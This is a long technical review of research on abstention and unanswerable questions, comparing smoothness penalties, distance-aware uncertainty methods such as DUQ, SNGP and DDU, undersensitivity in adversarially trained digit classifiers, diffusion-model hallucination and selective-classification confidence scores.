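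Neural networks in 2018 could already respond strongly to a changed name when the training data required it. That year, Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested a system on answerable questions mixed with questions that a program had made unanswerable by replacing names, numbers and other words. The system reached an F1 of 89.6 on this mix, but only 67.6 when crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions. A smoothness penalty would reduce the response to such replacements, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

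### Abstaining when the answer is still there

Training with unanswerable questions can also make a model abstain too readily. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) left the questions unchanged and added a misleading sentence to each passage. In one example, the passage gives the Colorado River as the answer to a question about the body of water to the east. The added sentence, "Sea is the name of the water body that is found to the west," does not change that answer.

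BERT, RoBERTa and the BERT variant SpanBERT were fine-tuned on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost on answerable questions when the misleading sentence appeared.

| Training | BERT | RoBERTa | SpanBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 24.6 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 23.2 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0, null answer disabled | 18.9 | 16.4 | 15.5 |

The models trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, had learned to reject the misleading sentence, but they often abstained instead of returning to the right one. Between 15% and 21% of the answerable questions went from a correct answer to the null answer. Because of these unnecessary abstentions, the models appeared more robust than the others only when Tran and colleagues removed the null answer as an option. This isn't a practical solution, since it requires knowing in advance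 that the question has an answer.

A second attack added a sentence that repeats most of the question but inserts "not". F1 fell by 57 to 61 points, mostly because the models switched to the null answer. Tran and colleagues think these models find the sentence most similar to the question and abstain if it contradicts the question, regardless of the rest of the passage. Such a model could correctly abstain on the Davis question because the passage has "Duval" where the question has "Davis", and still be wrong if the next sentence mentioned Davis County. A model can therefore be accurate on near misses by using a rule that fails elsewhere.

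In a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, Tran and Kretchmar (2024) changed how the models represent abstention. They trained the model to give every candidate a negative score when a question has no answer, instead of giving the null answer its own score. They also gave some answerable questions a second correct answer, so that the model couldn't rely on there being only one. After these changes, the two attacks lowered scores by an average of 13.2 points, down from 40.7. On SQuAD 2.0 itself, F1 rose from 76.1 to 81.1 on unanswerable questions and fell from 83.3 to 78.4 on answerable ones, so the average of the two barely changed.

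These models can be too sensitive to a misleading sentence and not sensitive enough to a changed name. A smoothness penalty might reduce unnecessary abstention after small changes that leave the answer intact, even if it increased undersensitivity, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Language models in 2026

The leading general-purpose language models of early 2026 do about as well on SQuAD 2.0 as a fine-tuned RoBERTa, without training specifically for the task. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) gave several models 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, half of them unanswerable, and asked for an empty answer when the passage didn't answer the question. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the reference exactly on 85.2% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 86.7%. The larger RoBERTa that Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned reached 85.8%, and people reach 86.8% on the dataset's hidden test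 set. Fine-tuning raised an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 71.4% to 94.2%. These scores don't measure abstention alone, because they also count a correct paraphrase as an error. The dataset has been public since 2018, so the models may have seen some of it in training.

The two commercial models' answers to questions labelled unanswerable are harder to interpret. Another language model, which didn't see the labels, judged that the passage supported more than 90% of these answers. Some of the labels are certainly wrong, since Rajpurkar and colleagues found 7% of their sample to be answerable. But the judge might also overlook the same changed word that the first model did. Sekharan and colleagues don't treat the disagreements as proof of wrong labels. People would have to check the disputed questions to find out how much undersensitivity remains.

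*Load-Bearing Context* tests models with smaller changes, though it alters the supporting material instead of the question. It uses 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out an unfamiliar language from translated examples. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions depend on it, so deleting that example should make both unanswerable. Three leading language models rarely abstained after such deletions, although they were instructed to abstain when information was missing.

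However, the models often still gave the right answer. They may have remembered the published puzzles or inferred the missing word from related forms, and the method for identifying unanswerable questions is only approximate. Answering 1968 to the Davis question is clearly an error, but translating *hoti* correctly is not, even if the model was supposed to abstain. The test therefore shows that these models disregard some instructions to abstain, but it is an imprecise measure of undersensitivity. Nobody seems to have repeated Welbl and colleagues' search on current language models.

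In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on internal activations, as Kamiński and colleagues did. Zhang and Liu's team used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On SQuAD 2.0 articles absent from the training data, the classifiers ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.947 for Qwen and 0.934 for Gemma.

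When Zhang and colleagues deleted the passages from the unanswerable training examples but kept the questions and labels, AUROC fell to 0.923 and 0.904. Recalibrating both versions on the same data did not remove the gap. One deleted passage was about the Eastern Bloc, and its question was about the Western Bloc. A classifier trained only on easy cases, which have no passage, learns less about near misses like this one.

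### A smoothness-trained model on SQuAD 2.0

Liu, Cheng and colleagues tested a smoothness penalty on this dataset in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020). Their method, ALUM, uses almost the same worst-case penalty as SMART. They applied the penalty during the second half of BERT's pre-training on predicting missing words, then fine-tuned the model on SQuAD in the ordinary way.

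| Model | F1 on SQuAD 1.1 | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 88.5 | 76.5 |
| BERT Base, longer pre-training | 89.6 | 77.8 |
| BERT Base with ALUM | 90.8 | 80.2 |

The longer-trained model is the fairer comparison, because its training took about as long as ALUM's. ALUM beat it by 1.2 points on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer, and by 2.4 points on SQuAD 2.0, where half the questions have none. If the penalty had seriously harmed abstention, we would expect a smaller gain on SQuAD 2.0.

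Liu and colleagues did not report answerable and unanswerable questions separately, so abstention could have become worse despite the overall gain. That would require F1 on the answerable half to have risen by more than 4.8 points, four times the gain on SQuAD 1.1. This seems unlikely but is possible, since a model that abstains less often also gains on answerable questions. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, scores on the two halves moved almost five points in opposite directions while the overall score stayed the same.

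The result also doesn't show what would happen with a stronger penalty or one applied during fine-tuning. ALUM allows only the same tiny changes to the embeddings as SMART, so it may have little direct effect on how the model responds to a changed name. Fine-tuning had no penalty, so the model could become steep wherever SQuAD 2.0 required it. Liu and colleagues also combined ALUM with a smoothness penalty during fine-tuning, which improved results further, but they tested this only on tasks where every input has a correct label.

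*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) provides suitable data for a more direct test: 800 pairs from SQuAD 2.0, each with one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same paragraph. Researchers could fine-tune a model with several strengths of Jacobian penalty, retune the threshold for each, and report how often the model gets both questions in a pair right.

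## What does too much smoothness do in image classifiers and generators?

Researchers have tested the risks of smoothness more directly on images than on text. The clearest harm appears with handwritten digits altered so that people see a different digit. Classifiers trained to withstand small changes often kept their original answer on these images, more often than an ordinary classifier did. The evidence about unfamiliar images is more mixed. Several methods set a minimum on a network's sensitivity so that unfamiliar images stand out, but on some tests nearly all of the improvement came from other parts of those methods. In image generators, a training term that works against smoothness reduced the share of impossible images, although a generator cannot abstain.

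### Confidence as a distance

An ordinary classifier has to divide a total probability of 1 among its classes, even when none of them fits. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, avoid this with a method called DUQ. Each class $c$ has a centroid $e_c$, which is a running average of the features of its training images. The network turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $f(x)$, multiplies this by a learned matrix $W_c$ for each class, and measures how close the result is to the centroid:

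$$K_c(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries in the centroid, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly confidence falls with distance. The network picks the class with the largest $K_c$ and uses that value as its confidence. The image experiments used $\sigma = 0.1$, so $K_c$ is 1 at the centroid, 0.61 if every entry is off by 0.1, and 0.01 if every entry is off by 0.3. All the classes can score close to 0 at once, in which case the system can abstain.

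This works only if unfamiliar images end up far from the centroids, which the training loss doesn't require. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. A classifier can discard $x_2$ without losing accuracy, so it may give the input (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), even though no training example has an $x_2$ near 1000. This is called feature collapse, and whether it does any harm depends on what $x_2$ means. If $x_2$ is a medical measurement, an extreme value should lower the network's confidence, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network should ignore it. The training labels don't show which case applies.

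Smoothness alone doesn't prevent feature collapse, because a constant function is perfectly smooth and maps every image to the same point.

### A penalty on too little sensitivity

DUQ therefore uses a two-sided penalty. Let $G$ be the squared length of the gradient of the summed class scores, $\lVert\nabla_x\sum_c K_c(x)\rVert^2$. The two kinds of penalty are

$$\text{one-sided: }\lambda\max(0,\,G-1)\qquad\qquad\text{two-sided: }\lambda\,(G-1)^2 .$$

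The table shows their values for $\lambda=1$.

| $G$ | One-sided penalty | Two-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant function) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |

A constant function incurs no one-sided penalty, while the two-sided penalty pushes its slope up towards 1.

The only direct comparison of the one-sided and two-sided penalties uses a toy dataset called two moons, in which points on a plane form two interlocking crescents. With the two-sided penalty, the network was confident near the crescents and uncertain elsewhere. With the one-sided penalty, regions of high confidence extended into areas with no data, much as they did with no penalty.

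Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of this result speculative, because the penalty controls the slope in only one direction at each point. If the gradient is (1, 0), for example, the two-sided penalty is zero, but the network's output is still insensitive to $x_2$. Penalising the Jacobian of the whole feature vector would cover more directions. They tried this with random projections like those of Hoffman and colleagues, but the estimates were too noisy to give good results on larger datasets.

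The penalty also conflicts with the training loss. $K_c$ is flat at its peak, so an image exactly at its centroid has a gradient of almost zero and receives nearly the full penalty. This may be one reason the penalty lowers accuracy somewhat.

The two-sided penalty discourages a network from ignoring its input, but like a one-sided penalty, it also discourages the steep drop in confidence that a near miss requires. The sum of the class scores is close to 1 when an image clearly fits one class and close to 0 when it fits none, so it resembles the confidence used to decide whether to abstain. At a slope of 1, moving the input by 0.1 changes this sum by only about 0.1. This drawback follows from the formula, and the DUQ experiments didn't test it.

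### What the DUQ penalty added

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well their confidence ranked CIFAR-10 test images above SVHN house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax network | 94.1 | 0.906 |
| DUQ without a penalty | 94.2 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with the two-sided penalty | 93.2 | 0.927 |

The penalty raised DUQ's AUROC by 0.066 and lowered its accuracy by one point. But DUQ without the penalty did worse than an ordinary softmax network, so the full method beat that network by only 0.021. Averaging five ordinary networks gave an AUROC of 0.933. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the penalty matters on CIFAR-10 because images within a class vary a lot, which encourages the network to discard differences between them.

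They also trained networks on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, and used MNIST digits as the unfamiliar images. AUROC was 0.948 without a penalty, rose to 0.955 at a penalty strength of 0.05, and fell to 0.932 at 0.5. The rise is about as large as the variation between runs. An ordinary network scored 0.843, so almost all the improvement came from using distance as the measure of confidence.

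The later decline shows that a penalty meant to preserve sensitivity can be too strong. The penalty could have forced the network to respond to irrelevant details, or its limit on high sensitivity could have made the network too flat, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also ran a test that counted mistakes on familiar images, which the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images does not. They mixed the familiar and unfamiliar test sets, let each system reject the inputs it was least confident about, and counted every answer to an unfamiliar image as an error. DUQ made fewer errors than an ensemble of ordinary networks on the clothing and digit images, and about as many on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

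### Limits from above and below

A more general way to rule out feature collapse is to make the network's features bi-Lipschitz. This means that for every pair of inputs,

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert ,$$

where $h(x)$ is the feature vector and $L_1$ is greater than zero. The upper limit is the usual Lipschitz condition. The lower limit prevents different inputs from having the same features.

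In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one that developed ALUM, try to meet this condition with a method called SNGP. SNGP applies spectral normalisation to networks with residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, so that $h(x)=x+g(x)$. If $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $\alpha<1$ and two inputs are a distance $d$ apart, adding $g$ changes that distance by at most $\alpha d$, so after the block it is between $(1-\alpha)d$ and $(1+\alpha)d$.

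A limit on the steepness of $g$ thus guarantees a minimum sensitivity for the whole residual block. Without it, the network could learn $g(x)=-x$, which cancels the input completely. In a plain network, the same technique only makes the function flatter.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For ten blocks with $\alpha=0.5$, the features could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58 times. With $\alpha=0.1$, they could only scale it by a factor between 0.35 and 2.6, but each block can then do little more than copy its input. The proof also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input, whereas image classifiers usually compress the input. Liu and colleagues consider preserving distances exactly impossible in practice and probably undesirable, so they tune the limit on the weights instead of fixing it at a value that satisfies the theorem.

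SNGP also replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. This layer produces a variance $v$ along with the class scores, and SNGP divides the scores by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$ before the softmax. With two classes and a score difference of 4, confidence is 0.98 when $v$ is 0 and 0.79 when $v$ is 20. The scores themselves also shrink far from the data, so the probabilities become nearly equal. Liu and colleagues prove that equal probabilities are the best choice in the worst case, when nothing is known about the correct labels of unfamiliar inputs.

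*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method, DDU. It trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary softmax layer, then fits a Gaussian distribution to the training features of each class. DDU treats an image as unfamiliar if its features have a low density under the combined distribution. It uses the softmax probabilities to tell whether a familiar image is ambiguous. DUQ tends to confuse unfamiliar images with ambiguous ones, because an image halfway between two centroids is far from both.

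### Does the constraint itself help?

Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of SNGP separately. The table shows the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The networks in the first two columns of results were trained on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the language model BERT learned to recognise requests for 150 chatbot services and had to abstain on any other request.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Out-of-scope requests |
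|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.969 |

Spectral normalisation made no clear difference on these images, with or without the Gaussian process, but it helped on the chatbot requests in both cases. The chatbot result is evidence that limiting a network's steepness does not always harm abstention on text.

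The chatbot result has some limits. By itself, spectral normalisation lowered accuracy on in-scope requests from 96.5% to 95.4%, and the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of ranking, from 0.757 to 0.733. Both measures improved when SNGP added spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process. The out-of-scope requests were also natural sentences rather than in-scope requests with a word changed, so they were probably further from the training data than the Davis question is from the Duval question.

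Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on one large residual network, again with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. DUQ, which had earlier outperformed an ordinary softmax network, scored 0.937 and SNGP scored 0.940, both slightly below the softmax network's 0.944. DDU scored 0.979, about the same as an ensemble of five networks.

Mukhoti and colleagues then removed spectral normalisation from DDU, which lowered its AUROC to 0.961. In VGG-16, an older network without residual connections, the density score's AUROC was 0.893 without spectral normalisation and 0.896 with it. They conclude that sensitivity, which the residual connections provide, matters more than smoothness. The comparison is consistent with this conclusion but can't establish it, because the two networks differ in other ways and VGG-16 is less accurate (93.6% against 96.0%).

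Spectral normalisation evidently didn't harm VGG-16, although limiting the network's steepness without residual connections to guarantee sensitivity could have worsened feature collapse. The density score barely changed, and the AUROC of the softmax score rose from 0.858 to 0.875. A stronger constraint might have done harm.

The methods gain less on harder data. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-O, a set of objects from other classes that researchers chose because classifiers mistake them for familiar ones. Softmax scored about 0.51 with a ResNet-50 and 0.50 with a wider residual network, roughly chance. DDU did better, at 0.59 and 0.63, and beat an ensemble of three networks, but these scores are still too low for reliable abstention. With VGG-16, DDU scored only 0.52.

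DUQ is also hard to scale. Liu and colleagues report that the two-sided gradient penalty can make deep residual networks unstable to train, and Mukhoti and colleagues could not get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100.

An abstaining system must recognise which of its own answers are likely to be wrong, as well as detect unfamiliar datasets. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested DUQ, SNGP, DDU and related methods on images that gradually became less like the training data. These were artificially corrupted photographs and street scenes in which a network has to label every pixel. The methods detected unfamiliar data well, but as conditions changed, their uncertainty was a poor guide to how often the network was wrong, which the paper calls poor calibration. For some of the constraints, greater strength was only weakly associated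 with better results.

A bi-Lipschitz network may also place a near miss too close to an answerable question. Liu and colleagues say that the distance between two sentences should reflect their meaning, but spectral normalisation works with ordinary distances between vectors. If the Duval and Davis questions are 0.5 apart, their features are between $0.5L_1$ and $0.5L_2$ apart. The features can't coincide, but a system that measures familiarity by distance may still rate the Davis question as very familiar. More generally, Postels and colleagues note that the bi-Lipschitz condition depends on a fixed measure of distance, which is hard to choose for complex data.

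### When a digit changes and the prediction doesn't

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested undersensitivity directly in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for small changes to an image that make people see a different digit but leave the network's answer the same. An ordinary adversarial change instead alters the network's answer but not the correct one.

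Their procedure for MNIST didn't use any particular classifier:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8.
2. Shift and rotate training images of other digits slightly, and find the one that is closest to the test image.
3. Move the test image towards this neighbour, subject to a limit on the change.

One version limited how many pixels could change, and the successful examples changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Another version limited the change in each pixel to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Tramèr and colleagues made 100 images with each setting, and one of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

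Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label. They agreed completely on the labels of 98 of 100 unaltered images. The automatic method succeeded on 55% of images when it changed a few pixels, on 21% with a limit of 0.3, and on 37% with a limit of 0.4. Hand edits within the 0.4 limit succeeded on 88%.

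The next table shows how often three classifiers agreed with people on the successful automatic changes. Two were trained adversarially, meaning they learned to give the original label even after the most damaging small change an attack can find. All three were 99% accurate on unaltered digits.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed (%) | Limit of 0.3 per pixel (%) | Limit of 0.4 per pixel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
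| Ordinary training | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Trained against changes with a total length of up to 2 | 27 | 5 | 19 |

The classifier trained against changes of up to 0.3 disagreed with people on every image in the middle column, where all the changes were within that range. The percentages come from only 55, 21 and 37 images, so small differences mean little. But Tramèr and colleagues also tested three other robust classifiers, and all five did worse than the ordinary one in every column. The ordinary classifier also missed many of the changes, so robust training worsened an existing weakness.

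A mathematical guarantee can make this problem harder to see. One classifier had a proof that at least 87% of its answers on the test set were correct and would stay the same after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On all 100 images altered automatically within that limit, it gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the correct answer never changes within the limit.

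Tramèr and colleagues also trained classifiers against changes of different sizes. The larger the changes in training, the less often the classifiers agreed with people on the altered digits. Even classifiers trained against changes of less than 0.1 did worse than the ordinary classifier. They were also undersensitive to changes larger than those used in training. A classifier trained against changes of up to 0.2 did worse than the ordinary one on images altered by 0.3 or more, although robustness to harmful changes usually disappears outside the training range.

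If language models behave the same way, the noise-based penalties SMART and R3F could weaken the response to a changed name, even though their noise is far smaller than that change. But the effect could be negligible, because their noise is only 0.00001 per entry, while 0.2 is a fifth of the full brightness range.

Adversarial training and Jacobian penalties both discourage a network from reacting to small changes, but they are different methods. The wider margins that Hoffman and colleagues' penalty produced on MNIST may include images that people would label differently, but nobody seems to have repeated the human-labelling test with a Jacobian penalty.

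### Why the training data hid the problem

Distances measured within a dataset can exaggerate the real distance between classes, which weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that real classes are far enough apart for a smooth classifier. They found that the closest MNIST images with different labels were 0.737 apart, but Tramèr and colleagues could change the digit that people saw by altering each pixel by no more than 0.3. MNIST contains few such close pairs because its digits are centred, straightened and clean.

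Clean data also let a network succeed with the wrong features. For example, the number of bright pixels is a poor definition of an 8, but it is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, and a change of 0.4 per pixel doesn't destroy this clue. Reading systems that pick the only date in a passage use a similar shortcut. A penalty that favours stable features could make networks more likely to use such shortcuts.

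Training on rotated and shifted digits helped the robust classifiers agree with people more often, but those also trained on large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary classifier.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem in principle. If two inputs with the same label were always closer together than two with different labels, a classifier could copy the label of the nearest known example and never be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself. Ordinary distances are far from having this property. In one example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changed the image by the same total amount as adding random noise that people could not see.

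These experiments test changes that give an image a new correct label, not changes that leave it without one. The classifiers had no null answer, and Tramèr and colleagues excluded changes that left no recognisable digit. People disagreed about some of the altered images, which come closest to calling for abstention, but the comparison in the table leaves them out. The results show that training for stability can make a network miss a change that alters the correct label, but they don't show how such a network would behave if it had learned to abstain on illegible digits.

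### Impossible images between the modes

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density, $s(x)=\nabla\log p(x)$, and is unrelated to a classifier's scores. The score points towards more probable images, and the model moves the image in that direction. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the learned score is too smooth.

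Their simplest dataset contains numbers clustered around three modes, or peaks, at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.035, so almost no data should fall between them. To keep the gaps empty, the score has to reverse abruptly halfway between neighboring modes. Between 1.0 and 1.5, it goes from about −190 to +190 over a distance of 0.02. A smoother score pushes samples away from the midpoint less strongly, so more of them can end up there.

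Bhosale and colleagues made the score smoother by penalising large weights or by using less training data. Both changes produced more samples between the modes. Neither change isolates the effect of smoothness, because a network with smaller weights or one trained on less data may be worse in other ways.

They also give a theoretical argument. Consider a point $x$ at a distance $\delta$ from the real data. If the score has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ and a size of at most $S$ in the surrounding region, the model's density at $x$ is at least

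$$p(x)\;\ge\;C_b\,\exp\left(-S\delta-\frac{L}{2}\delta^2\right),$$

where $C_b$ is the lowest density that the model assigns to any point in the real data. The proof starts at the nearest real data point and follows a straight line to $x$. The score limits how fast the log density can fall along the way, so a model with a small, smooth score must leave some probability outside the data.

A lower bound can't prove that a steeper score removes this probability, because it only limits how low the density can go. With $C_b=1$, $S=4$ and $\delta=0.25$, raising $L$ from 8 to 80 lowers the bound from 0.29 to 0.03, but the actual density could be 0.5 in both cases.

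The term with $L$ is also unnecessary. Since the score never exceeds $S$ along the line, the log density can't fall by more than $S\delta$. The density is therefore at least $C_be^{-S\delta}$, or 0.37 in this example, for any $L$. The Lipschitz constant would matter if $S$ were only the size of the score at the starting point. As stated, the result connects impossible images to a score that is too small, not specifically to one that is too smooth.

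The practical method adds a training term that is large when the Jacobian of the score is small:

$$\frac{1}{\lVert J\rVert^2+\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is the opposite of an ordinary Jacobian penalty. Computing the Jacobian for whole images would take too much computation, so Bhosale and colleagues estimate it from the variances that the model predicts at each denoising step, with a small variance standing for a large Jacobian. The term has the most weight in the last steps, when impossible details tend to appear.

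The table shows how often models that work directly on pixels produced impossible images, such as a chessboard with two white kings. Human annotators judged the hands, a classifier flagged unclear digits, and automatic rules checked the rest.

| Images | Without the term (%) | With the term (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 29.5 | 3.0 |
| Hands | 23.3 | 5.2 |
| Playing cards | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 4.5 | 3.5 |
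| Chessboards | 71.0 | 56.0 |

Bhosale and colleagues summarise the reduction as up to about 25%. They seem to mean percentage points, because the share of impossible shapes fell by 90% in relative terms. Reductions were generally smaller in models that work on a compressed version of the image. For example, the share for hands fell from 19.7% to 16.5%.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the baseline varies a lot. A separate comparison on hands gives 11.0% without the term and 5.0% with it. Learning the variances can also help without the extra term, and on chessboards this accounted for slightly more than half of the increase in valid new positions over a basic model. A very strong term made impossible images more common again because it interfered with learning to remove noise, so a larger Jacobian is useful only up to a point.

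Generation is only an analogue of abstention, because a diffusion model starts from random noise instead of a question and always produces an image. Both need a sharp change over a short distance. The score has to reverse between two modes, much as the answer margin has to change sign between "Duval" and "Davis". But an overly smooth reading system can still give an answer that would be right for a neighbouring question, such as 1968, whereas an overly smooth generator produces images that are not right for anything.

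## Which confidence scores and reject options work best in classifiers?

Averaging several separately trained networks is the most reliable way to improve abstention in a classifier. For a single network, the highest class probability is a confidence score that is hard to improve on, even by training an output specifically to abstain. Some popular training methods that raise accuracy or improve calibration make abstention worse, and smoothness penalties might too, although they work differently. Most of the experiments measure how well a classifier rejects its own mistakes on inputs that have an answer, so they give less evidence about inputs that have none.

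### When is an answer worth the risk?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it earns $p-c(1-p)$ points on average. This is positive only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied rejection in character recognition. With one candidate answer and a null answer, softmax gives $p/(1-p)=e^m$, where $m$ is the answer margin, so the rule means answering when $m>\ln c$.

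| Cost of a wrong answer, $c$ | Answer if the probability exceeds | Answer if the margin exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 25 | 0.962 | 3.22 |

For example, an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.5 points on average when $c=4$, but loses 1.6 when $c=25$.

The probability $p$ has to account for the chance that no answer is right. Suppose 30% of questions of some type are unanswerable, and a reading system answers 95% of the rest correctly. Then $p$ is 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67, and the system should abstain when $c=4$. A system that has no null answer and is calibrated only on answerable questions would report 0.95 and answer.

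Chow's rule requires calibrated probabilities, whereas a system that answers a fixed share of its inputs only needs to rank them correctly. If a smoothness penalty shrinks the margin of the Duval question from 5 to 2, a system using Chow's rule at $c=25$ abstains on it unless someone retunes the threshold.

### Highest probability and highest score

The most popular confidence score is the highest class probability, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) and many other papers call the softmax response. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a classifier output the true probability of every class, no other score would give fewer errors at the same coverage. An alternative is the maximum logit, the highest class score before the softmax. The table compares the two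 on three invented inputs.

| Input | Class scores | Highest probability | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | (10, 4, 4) | 0.995 | 10 |
| Ambiguous | (10, 10, 4) | 0.50 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar | (3, −3, −3) | 0.995 | 3 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the highest probability is the same for the first and third inputs. The maximum logit separates them, but only because this unfamiliar input has low scores for every class. Hein and colleagues showed that the scores of a ReLU network can grow without limit far from the data. The maximum logit also fails to flag the ambiguous input, which the highest probability flags. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding that scores designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs are poor at detecting ordinary mistakes.

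Neither confidence score helps if the network is undersensitive. For example, if replacing "Duval" with "Davis" leaves the class scores at (10, 4, 4), the Davis question looks familiar and clear.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* criticises softmax-based scores for depending on the scale of the class scores, and proposes measures based on margins between the raw scores. In the earlier temperature-scaling example, dividing by 3 reversed the ranking of (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3) by highest probability. The gap between the top two scores is 1 for the first input and 0.1 for the second, and dividing both by 3 keeps them in order. A smoothness penalty that shrank every score by the same factor therefore couldn't change a ranking based on this gap.

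### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the probabilities of networks trained from different random initial weights. If three of five networks give class A a probability of 0.98 and the other two give it 0.05, the average is 0.61. At a threshold of 0.8, the ensemble abstains even though each network is confident, because the average also reflects disagreement between the networks, which a single network's probability doesn't measure.

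Ensembles miss mistakes that all their members make. If the training data let every network answer "when" questions without using the county name, all five may answer 1968 to the Davis question. Adding the same uniform penalty to each network could make such mistakes more common, but this is an inference.

By contrast, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) suggests that adversarial training improves abstention by making an ensemble's probabilities smoother around the training data and its members more diverse. This is plausible for noisy versions of an answerable input, where confidence should stay stable, but less plausible for near misses.

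Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network by running it several times with different parts switched off and treating variation in the results as uncertainty. *The Art of Abstention* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021) compared this with using the network's highest class probability as the confidence score, which takes only one run. The comparison covered BERT, its smaller relative ALBERT and an older type of language network on three text-classification tasks. With ten runs per input, dropout gave a worse trade-off between coverage and risk in almost every case. It needed at least 20 runs to come close to the highest probability.

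### Outputs trained to abstain

Three well-known methods train a classifier and its abstention signal together. SelectiveNet, which *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes, has three outputs that share most of the network. One predicts the class. Another gives a selection score $g$ between 0 and 1, which determines whether to answer. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, training minimises

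$$\frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g(x_i)}+\lambda\max\Big(0,\;\kappa-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g(x_i)\Big)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the desired coverage. With losses of 0.1 and 2.0 and selection scores of 1 and 0.2, the first term is 0.42, compared with an ordinary average of 1.05. The network can thus reduce its loss by giving hard examples a low $g$, and the second term prevents it from rejecting nearly everything. The remaining output predicts the class of every training example, so that the shared layers keep learning from hard ones. SelectiveNet ignores this output after training.

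Deep Gamblers adds an abstention class and treats prediction as a bet. The network divides its money between the classes and a reserve that it keeps whatever happens. A bet on the right class pays $o$ times the stake, and training maximises the average logarithm of the final sum:

$$\log\big(o\,p_y+p_{\text{abstain}}\big).$$

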